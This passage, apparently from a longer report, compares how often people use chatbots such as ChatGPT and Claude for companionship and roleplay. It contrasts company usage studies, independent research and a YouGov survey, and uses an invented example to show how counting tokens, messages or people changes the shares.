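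Games and role play made up 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, according to a United Nations University article about the study. Neither category measures companion use. The first includes people who treat the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, so it combines romantic role play with dungeon adventures. The second includes anyone who asks how to apologise to a sister, whether or not they want ChatGPT's friendship. Someone who chats about football every night because the house is empty might be in neither, since small talk is a separate category, as is writing fiction.

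In the same study, OpenAI also sorted messages by intent and classed 11% of usage as "expressing", which usually involves personal reflection, exploration or play. Neither this figure nor the 0.4% measures the amount of companionship.

OpenAI's newer *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 from individual accounts, excluding business accounts and the coding tool Codex. It classifies use by high-level topic and by intent, which is too broad to distinguish a lonely user from someone playing a game. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports on the first release in this series, which drew on 100,000 conversations and found that the share of work-related messages fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. The growth of personal use is weak evidence about companionship, because personal use includes recipes, health questions and shopping.

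Researchers outside OpenAI have found similar proportions. In a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who exported their complete histories for payment. Using OpenAI's topics, they classed 3.9% of conversations as "self-expression", a broad group that includes small talk, roleplay and personal reflection. OpenAI's own figure was 5%. Reflective and companion-like conversations were a small share but grew slowly in all four countries. When the researchers used a program to group the conversations without preset topics, self-reflection and emotional support was among the five largest groups in Brazil. These shares may be too low, since people with intimate chats have reason not to hand them over.

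### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) comes closer to the question. Anthropic took about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts over thirteen days in April 2025 and had a small Claude model sort them. A conversation could have several labels, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) gives the definitions:

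- **Companionship:** the user seeks friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection, either from Claude or from a character it plays.
- **Romantic roleplay:** the roleplay centres on affection or love, such as pretending to date.
- **Sexual roleplay:** the roleplay contains detailed descriptions of sexual acts.

Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations as "affective", meaning that people came with an emotional or psychological need. Most of these were about personal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, or fewer than about 22,000 in the sample. Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%.

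The 0.5% is a reasonable attempt to measure companion use, but a poor estimate of how much people roleplay with Claude, because it leaves out several kinds of roleplay. Anthropic first removed conversations meant to produce content, including stories and fictional dialogues, and then removed roleplay with fewer than four user messages. There was also no category for games, so a murder mystery with the detective would have been classed as "other" and left out of the results, even though "Roleplaying Games" was the largest label within OpenRouter's roleplay category.

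Rare categories are also hard to measure accurately. Human raters checked 100 conversations and agreed with the model's choice of category 84.3% of the time. If the model had wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 200 as companionship, those errors alone would have produced a share of 0.5%. Anthropic acknowledges that one group of "companionship" conversations, about difficulties in romantic relationships, may have been requests for advice.

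The wording of the question is another source of error. Anthropic developed its definitions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a later project with outside researchers, Anthropic (2026) found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. This is less of a concern for the companionship figure, because the raters' check in 2025 used real Claude conversations.

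In the study, people who sought company from Claude often brought up persistent loneliness, existential dread or trouble forming relationships. Some longer counselling and coaching conversations turned into companionship, though the users hadn't come for that.

For its 2026 follow-up, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Around 6% asked for guidance on a personal decision, with questions such as "Should I…?". This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.9%, since guidance includes careers, money and health. Requests for relationship advice, which are different from treating Claude as a partner, made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all conversations.

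### What people report

Surveys give much higher numbers. For Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet, between 18 and 22 May 2026. The university reports that 27% had social or emotional interactions with AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A sample of 1,000 of these users answered detailed questions. Multiplying the percentages from that sample by 0.27 gives rough percentages for all American adults online.

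| Answer | Share of the 1,000 users | Rough share of US adults online |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreed that "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone" | 38% | 10% |
| Considered their chatbot a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | 24% | 6% |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 11% | 3% |
| Had ever used AI for sexual chat or roleplay | 9% | 2% |

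The university calls the whole 27% "AI companion users", which is a broad use of the term. Two thirds of them had asked for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, and 36% wouldn't miss their personal conversations with AI at all. The 8% who have a chatbot they consider a friend, or the 10% who sometimes chat to feel less alone, are closer to what most people mean by companionship. Far more people in this survey reported chatting to feel less alone than had ever tried sexual chat or roleplay, so sexual content is a poor proxy for companion use.

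Attachment seems to be strongest among a small group of heavy users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined an analysis of ChatGPT conversations with a 28-day trial of nearly 1,000 people. Very heavy users tended to report more dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. Among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, OpenAI found that only a small group often had emotional conversations, and those people were more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend".

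*People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of research on AI companion users, reports that heavy use of character and companion apps also correlates with lower emotional well-being. Unhappy or isolated people may use these apps more, so the correlation doesn't show that the apps make people unhappy. Nor does it show how many users are attached to a character. SillyTavern's users may also differ a good deal from people who download a ready-made companion.

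### Why the figures are so far apart

These sources count different things, and none of their categories match.

| Source | What it counts | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens on open-weight models | Roleplay | about 52% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | Games and role play | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | Companionship, romantic and sexual roleplay | under 0.5% |
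| Elon University | US adults online | Consider their chatbot a friend | about 8% |

An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose a service has 1,000 users. In a month, 990 of them each ask 20 separate questions, and each question and its answer together take 1,000 tokens. The other ten users each have ten conversations of fifty exchanges with the detective. Because the app resends the history, each conversation takes 457,500 tokens, as calculated earlier.

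| What is counted | Questions | Character chat | Character chat's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Conversations | 19,800 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Messages from users | 19,800 | 5,000 | 20% |
| Tokens | 19.8 million | 45.75 million | 70% |

Ten people, 1% of the total, produce 70% of the tokens, but a study that counted conversations would put their activity at 0.5% of conversations. The table would be the same whether those ten people were lonely or were writing detective novels.

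Real use is also uneven, though less so than in the example. The people in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had an average of 162 ChatGPT conversations each but a median of 60, because a minority with very long histories pulled up the average. Surveys don't show this unevenness because they count someone who tried a romantic chat once the same as someone who has one every night.

Counting tokens instead of messages explains only part of the gap. In the invented example, a character-chat message uses about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary question. If such messages made up 0.4% of the total, as games and role play do on ChatGPT, they would account for only about 3.5% of tokens. Roleplay's share of all OpenRouter tokens in late 2025 was probably around a quarter. Most of the remaining difference must come from who uses each service and what they use it for. People use ChatGPT for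 homework, recipes and emails, while SillyTavern's users installed it specifically to talk to characters.

Companies' rules widen the gap further. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content and trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and it attributes the figure of less than 0.1% to this training. People who want such conversations have to go elsewhere, so Claude's low share is partly a result of company policy. In July 2025, by contrast, xAI added companion avatars to its Grok app, including one with sexual options. Moore and Zhao report that Grok's mobile use rose by nearly 40% that month, but xAI had released a new model five days before the avatars, so the two effects are hard to separate.

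Anthropic's study also covers only its own chat service, Claude.ai, so its sample excludes conversations with the detective through SillyTavern and OpenRouter, even when Claude writes his lines.
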